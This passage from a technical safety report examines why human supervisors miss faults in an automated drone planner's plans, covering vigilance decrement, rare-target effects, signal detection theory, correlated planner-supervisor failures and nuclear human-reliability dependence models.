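Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people monitor machines, objected to how researchers inferred complacency from missed failures. An operator monitoring several displays can look at only one at a time, so it makes sense for her to look rarely at a very reliable one. Even if she divides her attention perfectly, she will miss some failures that occur while she is looking elsewhere. Moray argued that researchers may call her complacent only after working out how often she should have looked and showing that she looked less often.

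Suppose an operator glances at six drones in turn and returns to each one every 30 seconds. If a warning stays on the screen for 10 seconds, she will miss it about two times in three because it will begin and end between her glances at that drone. This happens even though she gives all six drones equal attention and never rests.

Moray's argument is strong, and it means some published results may reflect sensible behaviour. The life-support experiments partly address it, because the researchers could work out which readings a person needed to verify a diagnosis and compare them with those the person opened. But this standard assumes that every diagnosis deserves a full check. If checking is slow and the aid is nearly always right, Moray could reply that skipping some checks is reasonable.

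Whether the supervisor is to blame matters little to a safety argument. If she misses two warnings in three, the engineer has to use that rate, even if nobody could have divided their time better. A division of attention that suits her daily work may also be far from what the safety argument needs, because her manager will notice late surveys every week but may wait years to see an accident caused by an unchecked forecast. Blame does affect the remedy. If she is already using her time well, telling her to try harder is pointless, and she will need fewer drones or a warning that stays on the screen longer.

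Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel raised a different objection in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), arguing that "complacency" replaces one label with another. An investigator finds that a crew overlooked a failure, writes that they were complacent, and cites the overlooked failure as evidence. No observation could prove such an explanation wrong, and it does not identify anything to change.

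Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, mainly to defend the related concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure these concepts separately from performance and use them to make predictions that experiments can refute.

Both sides are right about different uses of the word "complacency". An accident report that cites complacency without recording what the crew looked at explains very little. The 1993 experiment is harder to dismiss because participants did not miss failures when monitoring was their only task, as they should have if they were just poor monitors. The click logs from the simulated capsule go further, because they show what people failed to check before anyone knows whether they will make an error. A safety engineer can avoid most of the dispute by leaving "complacency" out of the argument and stating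 which data the supervisor opens, how often, and while doing what other work.

### What a claimed miss rate describes

Suppose a manufacturer tests the hypothetical supervisor in a quiet room and finds a miss rate of 10 per cent. On a working day she would miss far more, even with the same judgement, because she has time to check only some of the plans fully. The last column assumes 200 bad plans a year, as in the running example.

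| Conditions | Bad plans fully checked | Miss rate | Bad plans executed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet test | 100% | 10% | 20 |
| Ordinary day | 60% | 42% | 84 |
| Several drones in the air | 30% | 66% | 132 |

The operator's skill is the same in all three rows, so an engineer who writes that "the operator's miss rate is 10 per cent" is wrongly attributing to her a rate that reflects the conditions in the quiet room.

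Her history with the planner similarly affects how carefully she checks. If the test took place a week after the planner had made an embarrassing mistake, she was probably checking more carefully than she will after a year of good plans. She may also keep trusting the planner when the manufacturer releases a new version with new faults, and go on checking only the things that used to go wrong.

The display can also change the result. Aviation Today mentions a study in which 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists. The article does not give the number of crews, so the percentages may be imprecise. Still, a difference of that size is a good reason not to assume that a miss rate measured with one display applies to another.

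An engineer who claims a miss rate should therefore also state the conditions it applies to: how many vehicles the supervisor is watching, what other work she has, how long she has used this version of the planner, how recently she saw it fail, and which data she can see without opening another window. If the operator later gives her three more drones, the old miss rate is no longer evidence of how many bad plans she will miss.

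## Vigilance decrement and the rarity of bad plans

A supervisor who does not overtrust the planner and has no other work to distract her may still miss bad plans. Her attention may fade over a long watch, or she may see so few bad plans that she becomes slow to suspect one. The rarity of bad plans is probably the bigger problem for a supervisor who approves plans before they run.

### Mackworth's clock

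In 1944, a Royal Air Force report found that radar operators detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch, and fewer aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory and published his results in 1948. He had observers watch a clock hand that moved one step every second. About 24 times an hour it jumped two steps, which the observers had to report. Over a two-hour watch, they missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26 per cent in the second and 28 per cent in the last. Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement.

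One explanation is that monitoring uses up attention faster than the observer can restore it. Watching a clock hand for two hours is harder than it looks because the observer has to judge every step without a pause. If this is right, a more demanding task should produce a steeper decline. The other explanation, underload, is that the task is so monotonous that the observer's mind wanders and she keeps looking at the clock without taking in what it does. In that case, a more varied task should help.

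There is evidence for both depleted attention and underload. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes experiments in which observers lost more of their ability to recognise signals when events came quickly and they had to compare each one with a remembered standard. This fits depleted attention. But Mackworth found that a telephone call during the watch could reduce or remove the decrement, which fits underload better, since taking a call is not a rest. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. The review concludes that no single theory accounts for all the results. This makes it hard for a manager to decide whether to give the supervisor less to do, as depleted attention would suggest, or more, as underload would.

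Part of the decline may come from changing expectations rather than failing attention. Observers often start a watch expecting more signals than there will be, and report fewer as they learn the true rate. In 1978, the psychologist A. Craig analysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this explanation.

### Watching a screen and reading a plan

The clock test resembles monitoring a plan during execution more than approving one. A double jump lasted only a moment, and an observer who had looked away could not go back to it. Someone watching six drones can miss a brief warning in the same way. By contrast, a plan awaiting approval stays on the screen until the supervisor decides. According to the review, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline over a watch when the signals stay visible. A supervisor with thirty seconds to veto a plan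 falls between these cases, because she can look at it twice but cannot choose when it arrives.

The best evidence on self-paced work comes from breast cancer screening, where specialists examine each woman's X-ray images and decide whether to recall her for more tests. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed the decisions of 360 specialists, who chose their own pace and breaks, on more than a million women in England. As the specialists read up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled fell from 4.7 to 3.2 per cent. The share of cancers they detected did not change significantly.

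This is strong evidence that detection does not collapse in the first hour or two, but it does not rule out a moderate decline. For every five more women a specialist had read, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.994 to 1.0008. Compounded over 200 women, the lower end of that interval would reduce the odds by about a fifth. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also discuss a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, in which radiologists detected about 5 per cent fewer cancers after 100 cases than at the start of a session. They note that the radiologists may have put difficult cases aside for later.

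Only a few studies have looked for a vigilance decrement in people doing their real jobs, and their results conflict. The wartime radar study found one. A later study mixed simulated aircraft into live air traffic data for 16 radar operators and found none. At an international airport, baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes, but their detection fell over time when the bags came quickly.

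An engineer therefore has a good reason to limit uninterrupted monitoring, but a weaker reason to apply the same limit to a supervisor who approves plans at her own pace. The comparison with screening also assumes that the supervisor can slow down when she needs to. If her manager wants forty plans approved by noon, her work is more like that of the baggage screener with a fast belt. A specialist who speeds up still has the whole image in front of her, while a supervisor may save the same 19 seconds by not opening the wind forecast.

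### Missing what is rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they are fresh and can look for as long as they like. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, about 16 per cent when one in ten did, and about 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

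Volunteers who have pressed "no" a hundred times may simply press it again too fast. In some later search experiments, people caught many of these errors when they could change their answer. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that new screeners also missed rare threats, although trained people have more reason to be careful. Experienced radiologists seem to have the same difficulty.

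Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists without disturbing their normal work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old cases, 50 of them with cancer, into an American hospital's screening workload under invented names. The added cases raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3 per cent to only about 1 per cent, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising one. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

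| Setting | Prevalence of cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers at work, and all six readers in the laboratory found seven of those 15. Only the difference in missed cancers, not in false alarms, is statistically significant. Other things changed besides prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated at work, where they believed the patients were real, which would have reduced the misses there. That is reasonable, but the radiologists may also have been interrupted more at work than in the laboratory. With only 50 cancers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the miss rate at work is about 18 to 45 per cent.

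A particular kind of fault can be much rarer than bad plans in general. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* examined millions of searches in a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92 per cent of items that appeared in more than 1 per cent of searches, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared in less than 0.15 per cent. Professionals may do better than people playing a game. Still, if 2 per cent of plans are bad and there are twenty equally common kinds of fault, each kind appears in only 0.1 per cent of plans. A supervisor could be good at spotting routes through restricted airspace, which she sees every month, but poor at spotting an outdated forecast, which she rarely sees.

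*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* kept the total number of targets the same and changed only how often each kind appeared. People missed more of whichever kind was rarer, so fading attention does not explain this pattern.

### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

Signal detection theory explains how someone can miss more bad plans without becoming any worse at recognising them. In this theory, each plan looks more or less suspicious to the supervisor. Bad plans look more suspicious on average, but some sound plans look more suspicious than some bad ones. Her sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average impressions of bad and sound plans, measured in standard deviations. Her decision criterion is the level of suspicion at which she rejects a plan. If she raises the criterion, she misses more bad plans and rejects fewer sound ones, even though *d*′ stays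 the same. She can reduce both errors at once only if *d*′ increases.

The best place for the criterion depends on how common bad plans are. Let the impressions of sound plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of bad plans a normal distribution with mean *d*′ and the same standard deviation. A bad plan is then exp(*d*′*x* − *d*′²/2) times as likely as a sound plan to produce an impression of strength *x*. An ideal observer, for whom both errors cost the same, rejects a plan when it is more likely to be bad than sound. This happens when the ratio exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the prevalence of bad plans. Solving for *x* gives a criterion of ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d*′ + *d*′/2. She misses every bad plan whose impression falls below that level, so

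miss rate = Φ(ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d*′ − *d*′/2),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*.

A hypothetical supervisor with a *d*′ of 3.29 is very good at telling good plans from bad. If half the plans are bad, the logarithm is zero and her miss rate is Φ(−1.645), or 5 per cent. If 2 per cent are bad, as in the running example, the logarithm is ln 49, or about 3.89, and her miss rate rises to Φ(1.18 − 1.645), or about 32 per cent, even though her *d*′ is the same.

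| Share of plans that are bad | Miss rate | Sound plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 25% | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| 2% | 32% | 0.23% |
| 0.1% | 68% | 0.01% |

The supervisor misses many bad plans because her criterion for rejecting a plan suits their rarity and keeps her total errors low, not because she is careless. Out of 10,000 plans a year, 200 of them bad, she misses about 64 bad plans and rejects about 23 sound ones, for a total of about 87 errors. If she used the criterion that suits a prevalence of 50 per cent, she would miss only ten bad plans but reject 490 sound ones, for a total of 500 errors.

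The last two rows of the table also show why improving the planner helps less than one would expect from the formula for executed bad plans. Cutting the share of bad plans from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent reduces their number to a twentieth, but the ideal observer's miss rate more than doubles, so the number executed falls only to roughly a ninth, from 64 a year to about seven. Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk draw a related curve for the safety drivers of self-driving test cars, whose performance they expect to fall as failures become rare.

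### Making a miss cost more

Of course, an executed bad plan may destroy a drone, while a false rejection may cost ten minutes. If a miss costs *k* times as much as a false rejection, the ideal observer replaces (1 − *p*)/*p* in the formula with (1 − *p*)/(*kp*), which moves the criterion back towards rejection. For the same supervisor and a prevalence of 2 per cent:

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false rejection | Miss rate | Bad plans executed per year | Sound plans rejected per year |
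|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 64 | 23 |
| 10 | 12% | 25 | 163 |
| 49 | 5% | 10 | 490 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 1 | 2,290 |

If the supervisor treats a miss as 49 times as bad as rejecting a sound plan, this exactly offsets the rarity of bad plans, and the miss rate returns to 5 per cent. To let through only the one bad plan a year that the operator can accept, she would have to treat a miss as about a thousand times as bad and reject nearly a quarter of all sound plans. Few operators would accept that for long. If a better display raised her *d*′ to 4.2, she could reach the same miss rate while rejecting about 5 per cent of sound plans.

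People do not move their criterion as far as an ideal observer who weighs misses and false alarms equally. The radiologists' laboratory results imply a *d*′ of about 1.8. With that sensitivity and a prevalence of 1 per cent, the formula gives a miss rate of about 95 per cent, but the radiologists missed 30 per cent. They evidently thought it much worse to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the change, but it predicts the size poorly unless the engineer knows how the supervisor weighs the two errors.

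A shift in the criterion may not fully explain the higher miss rate either. If the radiologists had kept their laboratory sensitivity and become just cautious enough to recall 20 per cent of healthy women, they would have missed about 17 per cent of the cancers. The rest of the rise to 30 per cent would have to come from chance, since there were also only 50 healthy women, or from lower sensitivity at work, perhaps because they searched each image less thoroughly.

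Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, studied a task closer to plan approval. Participants decided whether a face matched the photograph on an identity document, which was fake in 10, 50 or 90 per cent of trials. In an experiment with 704 people, security staff such as bouncers, border officers and police accepted more fakes when fakes were rare, as did people without that experience. Most of the change was in the criterion, although sensitivity was also lower at 10 and 90 per cent than at 50. Participants reported their occupations to an online survey company, so some may have exaggerated their experience.

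Telling a supervisor that misses are serious may not be enough to shift her criterion. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, but that prevalence had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted. A supervisor's daily experience probably also pushes her toward approving plans, because delays bring complaints sooner than missed faults do.

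Rarity can also make people stricter. In prevalence-induced concept change, people widen their idea of a category as clear examples of it disappear, so a supervisor who has not seen a dangerous route for months might start to object to slightly untidy ones. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, considers how feedback affects searches for infrequent targets. Concept change would matter most when a plan's safety is a matter of judgement, such as whether a route passes too close to a storm, and less when there is a clear test, such as whether it crosses restricted airspace.

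Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether the vigilance decrement is a loss of sensitivity or a shift in the observer's criterion for reporting a signal. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity fell in most of them. Thomson and colleagues replied in 2016 that the usual measures can mislead when people make almost no false alarms. If an observer becomes more reluctant to report a signal, both her detections and her false alarms should fall, but false alarms that are already near zero have almost no room to fall, so the change looks like a loss of sensitivity. Other researchers dispute how much of the literature this explains. If a supervisor rejected only one or two sound plans in a test, an engineer reading the results will have the same difficulty telling the two explanations apart.

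### Why tests give low miss rates

Most tests contain a far higher share of bad plans than supervisors see on the job, because a test with a realistic share would take too long. If 2 per cent of plans are bad, a manufacturer would need 2,500 plans to show a supervisor 50 bad ones, and reviewing them would take more than 200 hours at five minutes each. A test with 50 bad plans and 50 sound ones takes a little over eight hours.

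Suppose the invented supervisor takes the shorter test and misses 5 per cent of the bad plans. An engineer who uses this figure in the safety argument will predict ten executed bad plans a year. If the supervisor behaves like the ideal observer with equal costs, the true number will be 64. If her miss rate instead rises in the same proportion as the radiologists' did when it went from 12 to 30 per cent, the number will be 25. Neither number is a reliable forecast, but both are well above ten. Most experiments on automated advice share the shorter test's weakness. The radiologists' study avoided it by planting known errors in ordinary work, but took nine months to collect 100 decisions.

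Comparing the false rejections in a short test with the override rate at work can show whether the supervisor works differently on the job. If she rejected 5 per cent of the sound plans in the test and applied the same standard at work, she would override at least 5 per cent of plans, even if the planner never made a mistake. An ideal observer who weighted misses and false rejections equally would override only about 1.6 per cent of plans when 2 per cent are bad. If the operator's log shows a rate close to that, either the supervisor has become more willing to accept plans or the sound plans in the test looked more suspicious than ordinary ones. In both cases, the engineer should stop using the 5 per cent miss rate until someone measures it again under working conditions.

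## When the planner and the supervisor fail on the same plans

A manufacturer might correct a supervisor's test result for complacency, workload and the rarity of bad plans, and arrive at a miss rate of 5 per cent. That figure may still be much too low, because supervisors tend to overlook mistakes in the same difficult plans that planners tend to get wrong.

Suppose nine in ten plans in the running example are easy, such as survey routes over open water in steady weather. The rest are hard, because the wind is changing or the route passes between several patches of restricted airspace. To find the supervisor's miss rate, the manufacturer put faults into a random sample of plans, most of them easy, and counted how many she approved.

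| | Easy plans | Hard plans | All plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans per year | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share the planner gets wrong | 0.5% | 15.5% | 2% |
| Bad plans per year | 45 | 155 | 200 |
| Share of faults the supervisor would miss | 2% | 32% | 5% |
| Bad plans executed per year | 0.9 | 49.6 | 50.5 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05, or ten bad plans executed a year. The true number is about 50, because more than three-quarters of the bad plans are hard ones. The manufacturer measured the 5 per cent miss rate correctly, but on faults spread evenly over all plans. The supervisor misses about 25 per cent of the bad plans this planner produces.

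### The covariance term

Let *a* be the probability that the planner gets a particular plan wrong, and *m* the probability that the supervisor would miss the fault if it did. Both vary from plan to plan. Averaged over all plans,

probability that a plan is bad and she misses it = (average *a*) × (average *m*) + Cov(*a*, *m*).

The covariance is the average of (*a* − average *a*) × (*m* − average *m*). It is positive if the plans that are harder than usual for the planner are also harder than usual for the supervisor. In the example it is 0.9 × (−0.015) × (−0.03) + 0.1 × 0.135 × 0.27, or 0.00405. Adding the product of the averages, 0.001, gives 0.00505, so the covariance accounts for about 40 of the 50 executed bad plans. Multiplying the averages is valid only when the covariance is zero.

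A correlation that many people would call weak can make joint failure much more likely. Suppose a planner fails on 200 of 10,000 plans (2 per cent) and the supervisor would miss 5 per cent of faults. If an analyst recorded for every plan whether the planner failed and whether the supervisor would have missed a fault, a correlation coefficient of about 0.13 between the two records would mean that joint failure was five times as likely as if the two were independent. The average rates alone are a poor guide to how often both fail, because the supervisor could miss anything from none to all 200 of the bad plans.

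The total also changes with the mix of plans. If bad weather raised the share of hard plans from 10 to 20 per cent, about 100 bad plans a year would go ahead, even though neither the planner nor the supervisor had got worse at either kind. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, similarly criticises estimates that use one accident rate per mile for self-driving cars in all conditions. In one of his calculations, the predicted accident rate can rise without any accident, because the cars have been driving more often in conditions that testers had judged rare.

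An engineer can avoid much of the error by doing the calculation separately for easy and hard plans and adding the results. This still assumes that *a* and *m* are unrelated within each group, which may be wrong. The hard plans could include some that are easy to check and others that almost nobody could check.

### From software versions to people

The identity comes from research on whether several programs are safer than one. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why these programs are unlikely to fail independently. Engineers had hoped they would, as hardware components often do.

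They defined θ(*x*) as the probability that a programmer picked at random from all those who might have done the job would write a program that fails on input *x*. If two programmers are picked at random, the probability that both programs fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this equals the square of the average failure probability plus the variance of θ. The variance is positive unless practically every input is equally difficult, so teams that have no contact can still produce programs that fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

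Suppose the operator in the running example bought a second planner with the same strengths and weaknesses as the first. If their failures were independent, both would fail on four plans in 10,000. Using the separate error rates for easy and hard plans, the number is about 24. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so they tried hypothetical distributions. Experiments published in 1986 and 1991 then found that separately written programs tended to fail together. Several versions were considerably more reliable than one, but far less reliable than they would have been if their failures were independent.

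*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between the two functions replaces the variance in the earlier model. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so programs developed by two sufficiently different methods could fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

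The planner and the supervisor work in very different ways, which is a reason to hope that they fail on different plans. Suppose the supervisor knows the coast well and would miss only 0.5 per cent of faults in the plans that are hard for the planner, but 5.5 per cent in the easy ones, where she pays less attention. Her average miss rate would still be 5 per cent, but only about three bad plans a year would go ahead. An engineer who wanted to claim this would need evidence that the supervisor misses fewer faults in the plans that are hard for the planner.

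Even a favourable match may not last, because developers improve the planner. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in software, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. The same could happen here if developers learn about the planner's faults mainly from the supervisor's rejections. In the running example, she catches about 150 bad plans a year and misses 50. If the developers eliminated 100 of the 150, the planner would produce half as many bad plans, but the same 50 would go ahead. Her miss rate would double from 25 to 50 per cent without any change in her skill.

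*Human-Machine Diversity in the Use of Computerised Advisory Systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies the idea of diversity to people who work with computer aids, using mammography as its case. The software marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray for the specialist who reads it. A faint tumour in dense tissue may be hard for both the software and the specialist to find, just as a hard plan may cause both the planner and the supervisor to make mistakes.

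A person's chance of missing something can also depend on what the computer has just done, which is not true of two programs running separately. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, give the example of an operator who fails to react to a danger because the computer raised no alarm. They object to calling this over-reliance, because the label may misrepresent the cause and lead to ineffective remedies. When their aid was silent about an event, Skitka's students likewise missed it far more often than students without an aid did. The *m* in the formula must therefore be the miss rate of a supervisor who can see the planner's output. If the manufacturer measured it while she worked alone, the prediction would be too low even if the covariance were zero.

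### Why both miss the same fault

Shared data is the simplest cause of these joint failures. If the planner uses an old wind forecast and the supervisor checks the route against the same forecast, she will also find the battery margin adequate. Her miss rate for this kind of fault is close to 100 per cent, however carefully she works. A separate display does not help if it uses the same file.

A shared display can have the same effect even when better data exist. A supervisor who sees the terrain only through the planner's map depends on the planner's choice of scale, layers and colours. The rover drivers at JPL avoided this problem in the narrow corridor on Mars because they also had pictures taken from the ground.

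Sometimes neither the planner nor the supervisor has been told something important. For example, a customer may forget to mention that divers will be working in the survey area. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), earlier studies identified ambiguities and omissions in the specification as an important source of faults common to several versions of a program, and programmers with the same training or reference materials tend to misread the specification in the same way. Similarly, a supervisor who trained in the simulator that the developers used to test the planner could overlook the same problems as the planner.

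A persuasive explanation can lead the supervisor to repeat the planner's mistake. If a language model writes that its route "avoids the shallow water to the north" when the shallow water is to the south, the supervisor may look north, find nothing wrong and approve the plan. The experiments on plausible plans suggest this happens, but they did not measure how much explanations increase the correlation between the model's errors and the reviewer's.

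Difficult conditions can also affect the planner and the supervisor at the same time. When the wind shifts, a planner may have to reroute six drones with little battery to spare, and the supervisor receives six new plans at once. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) lists high workload, time pressure and a series of distractions among the causes of linked failures in nuclear plants. It also describes crews who misunderstand the state of the plant and therefore dismiss readings that would have corrected them.

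### Joint reliability by multiplication

Some recent work on AI safety still multiplies average miss rates. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) criticises a test whose developers concluded that language models were unsafe because they identified fewer than 70 per cent of hazards in scientific laboratories. Radpour argues that the test should have considered the model together with the researcher it assists, since a hazard goes undetected only if both miss it.

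| Researcher finds | AI finds | Radpour's probability that both miss | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 8% | 0% to 20% |
| 80% | 70% | 6% | 0% to 20% |
| 50% | 70% | 15% | 0% to 30% |

Each of Radpour's figures is the product of the two miss rates, such as 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. The ranges, calculated for this report, show the joint miss rates that are possible with the same accuracies if the correlation is unknown. In the second row, the joint miss rate is 10 per cent if the AI misses half of the hazards that the researcher misses. If it misses all of them, the rate is 20 per cent, the same as for the researcher alone.

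Radpour recognises that correlated errors are the most dangerous case and calls for benchmarks that measure them. But the paper asserts that an AI adviser's errors "remain largely uncorrelated with human attentional failures", mainly on the grounds that a language model does not get tired or develop tunnel vision. That is a good reason to expect the AI and the human to make different errors late on a night shift, but it gives little reason to expect this for hazards that are hard to recognise at any hour, such as a build-up of static electricity that is not mentioned in the description of the experiment.

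Radpour also cites clinical studies in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent. This is evidence that the support helped, but not that the software's errors were independent of the doctors'. About 55 per cent of the original errors remained. If the software alone would have missed far fewer than 55 per cent of cases, either its errors overlapped with the doctors' or the doctors ignored some of its correct advice.

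These objections don't refute the paper's main argument, since an imperfect checker can be useful even if its errors are partly correlated with those of the person it checks. But the argument gives weaker support for relying on a supervisor to check a planner. In Radpour's laboratory, the AI looks for hazards that a person may have missed, whereas a supervisor reviews a finished proposal, which can influence her judgement before she has formed her own view.

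### THERP's five levels of dependence

THERP has given nuclear analysts a way to account for linked human errors since its first edition. The analyst estimates the probability *N* that a person will fail at a task considered alone. If someone has already failed at a related task, the analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence and uses the equation for that level to replace *N* with a higher value. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) reproduces the equations but multiplies each by the probability of the first failure to give the probability that both tasks fail. The table leaves out that factor and applies the equations to a supervisor with an *N* of 0.05 and 200 bad plans a year.

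| Dependence | Probability of the second failure, given the first | Supervisor's miss rate | Bad plans executed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 5% | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 9.75% | About 20 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 18.6% | 37 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 52.5% | 105 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 200 |

The running example's true miss rate of 25 per cent falls between moderate and high. The two levels give predictions that differ by a factor of almost three, and neither prediction is close to 50.

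The equations also limit how much credit an engineer can claim for the supervisor's check. Even if *N* were zero, the miss rate would be 1/20, or 5 per cent, with low dependence, about 14 per cent with moderate dependence, and 50 per cent with high dependence. The operator can accept at most 0.5 per cent, so an analyst who admits any dependence on THERP's scale cannot support that figure, however good the supervisor is. Starting from THERP's values for people who check a colleague's work may also count some dependence twice, because those values already reflect the checker's expectation that the work is right.

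Herberger and Boring object that the equations break the laws of probability, because the probability that two events both happen should not depend on which one the analyst considers first. With high dependence, a planner error rate of 2 per cent and an *N* of 5 per cent, starting from the planner gives 0.02 × 0.525, or about 1 per cent. Starting from the supervisor gives 0.05 × 0.51, or about 2.6 per cent, which is impossible because the planner fails on only 2 per cent of plans. An analyst can avoid the contradiction by always following the order of events. Herberger and Boring also note that THERP has no level for negative dependence, in which one failure makes the next less likely. For example, a supervisor who has just caught the planner in a mistake might check the next plan more carefully.

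They propose new levels of dependence that satisfy the laws of probability, found by repeatedly halving the distance between independence and the greatest possible dependence. For this supervisor, their low level gives a miss rate of about 17 per cent, compared with 9.75 per cent at THERP's low level. The new levels are more consistent, but an analyst still has to decide what counts as low.

### Second checkers and minimum probabilities

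SPAR-H, the simplified method that American regulators use, has the same five levels of dependence as THERP. The analyst chooses a level by considering whether the same crew performs both tasks, how close the tasks are in time and place, and whether new information arrives between them. When people check each other's work, dependence must be at least moderate if a second checker's failure would be the third error in a sequence. For the fourth error, it must be at least high.

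*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) limits the rule to cases where the checker is standing over the operator's shoulder as part of a recovery from error, and where their relationship matters. Two people who trust each other and use no form would be a typical case. Analysts may also choose a lower level if they record a good reason. If the planner's mistake counts as the first error and the supervisor's as the second, the rule sets no minimum for the supervisor and would affect only a second supervisor.

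The guidance is more useful for explaining why failures are linked. Whaley and colleagues attribute dependence to a mistaken mindset that persists from one task to the next. Their reasons for suspecting such a mindset include misleading feedback, hidden symptoms, and a situation that resembles one the operator has often met. A bad route that looks like many earlier good ones fits this description. Information from any source can reduce the dependence if it is enough to correct the mindset, so an up-to-date forecast from another supplier could justify assuming a lower level of dependence, but a second copy of the planner's forecast could not.

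Nuclear practice also discourages analysts from multiplying human error probabilities until the result is implausibly small. The NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* recommends that in an early, deliberately cautious analysis, the joint probability of several human failures should generally be at least 0.05. For the final analysis, Presley and colleagues report, it suggests a minimum of about one in 100,000 unless the analyst can justify a lower value. Some later documents lower this minimum to one in a million. The reasoning is that when the modeled errors become unlikely enough, rare events outside the model, such as an operator's heart attack, matter more. Whaley and colleagues put the rate of fatal heart attacks among men in their forties at about one in a million per hour.

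Presley and colleagues accept that a minimum can keep a badly analysed accident sequence from disappearing from the results, but they warn against applying it indiscriminately. If two sequences each receive the minimum because of the same possible heart attack, the analysis counts the heart attack twice. A plant with five chances to recover may look no safer than one with two, and the number doesn't show managers what to improve. The NRC's authors told Whaley and colleagues that they had meant the minimum mainly as a prompt to look for dependence.

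For the running example, the minimum of 0.00001 is too low to help. The operator's target of one executed bad plan in 10,000 is ten times higher, and the mistaken product of the averages, one in 1,000, is a hundred times higher. An engineer could underestimate the number of executed bad plans by a factor of five and still have an estimate far above the minimum. The minimum would be more useful as a warning to someone who multiplied the failure rates of a planner, a validator and two supervisors.

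The dependence levels and the minimums are not based on counts of how often a planner and its supervisor fail together. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts not to feel constrained by SPAR-H's table, and acknowledge that further guidance on choosing a level was still in development. For the same supervisor, one analyst could reasonably choose low dependence and predict 20 executed bad plans, while another could choose high and predict 105. Measuring the supervisor's miss rate on faults the planner really produces would make this choice unnecessary, because the measured rate would already include the covariance.

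Until somebody has measured dependence, assuming there is none is also a judgement, and probably a poor one. In the running example, assuming zero dependence underestimates the number of executed bad plans by a factor of five. Assuming complete dependence, which means the supervisor never catches a bad plan, overestimates it by a factor of four.

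## Design and staffing measures that reduce missed errors

In the running example, about 50 bad plans a year get past the supervisor, and all but one of them are hard plans. Checking the easy plans perfectly would prevent only one miss a year, so the most worthwhile measures are those that help catch errors in hard plans. Displays that show more of the planner's reasoning help moderately. An operator can also change the supervisor's training and working conditions, add a second supervisor, put a plan validator between the planner and the vehicle, or send the supervisor only some of the plans.

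### Training with failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared warning people about automation failures with letting them experience some. They trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants encountered faults that the aid did not announce, while the others were only told that it might fail. Those who had encountered unannounced faults later monitored the process more carefully and missed fewer of them. But they did not check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, and they made no fewer errors by following wrong ones.

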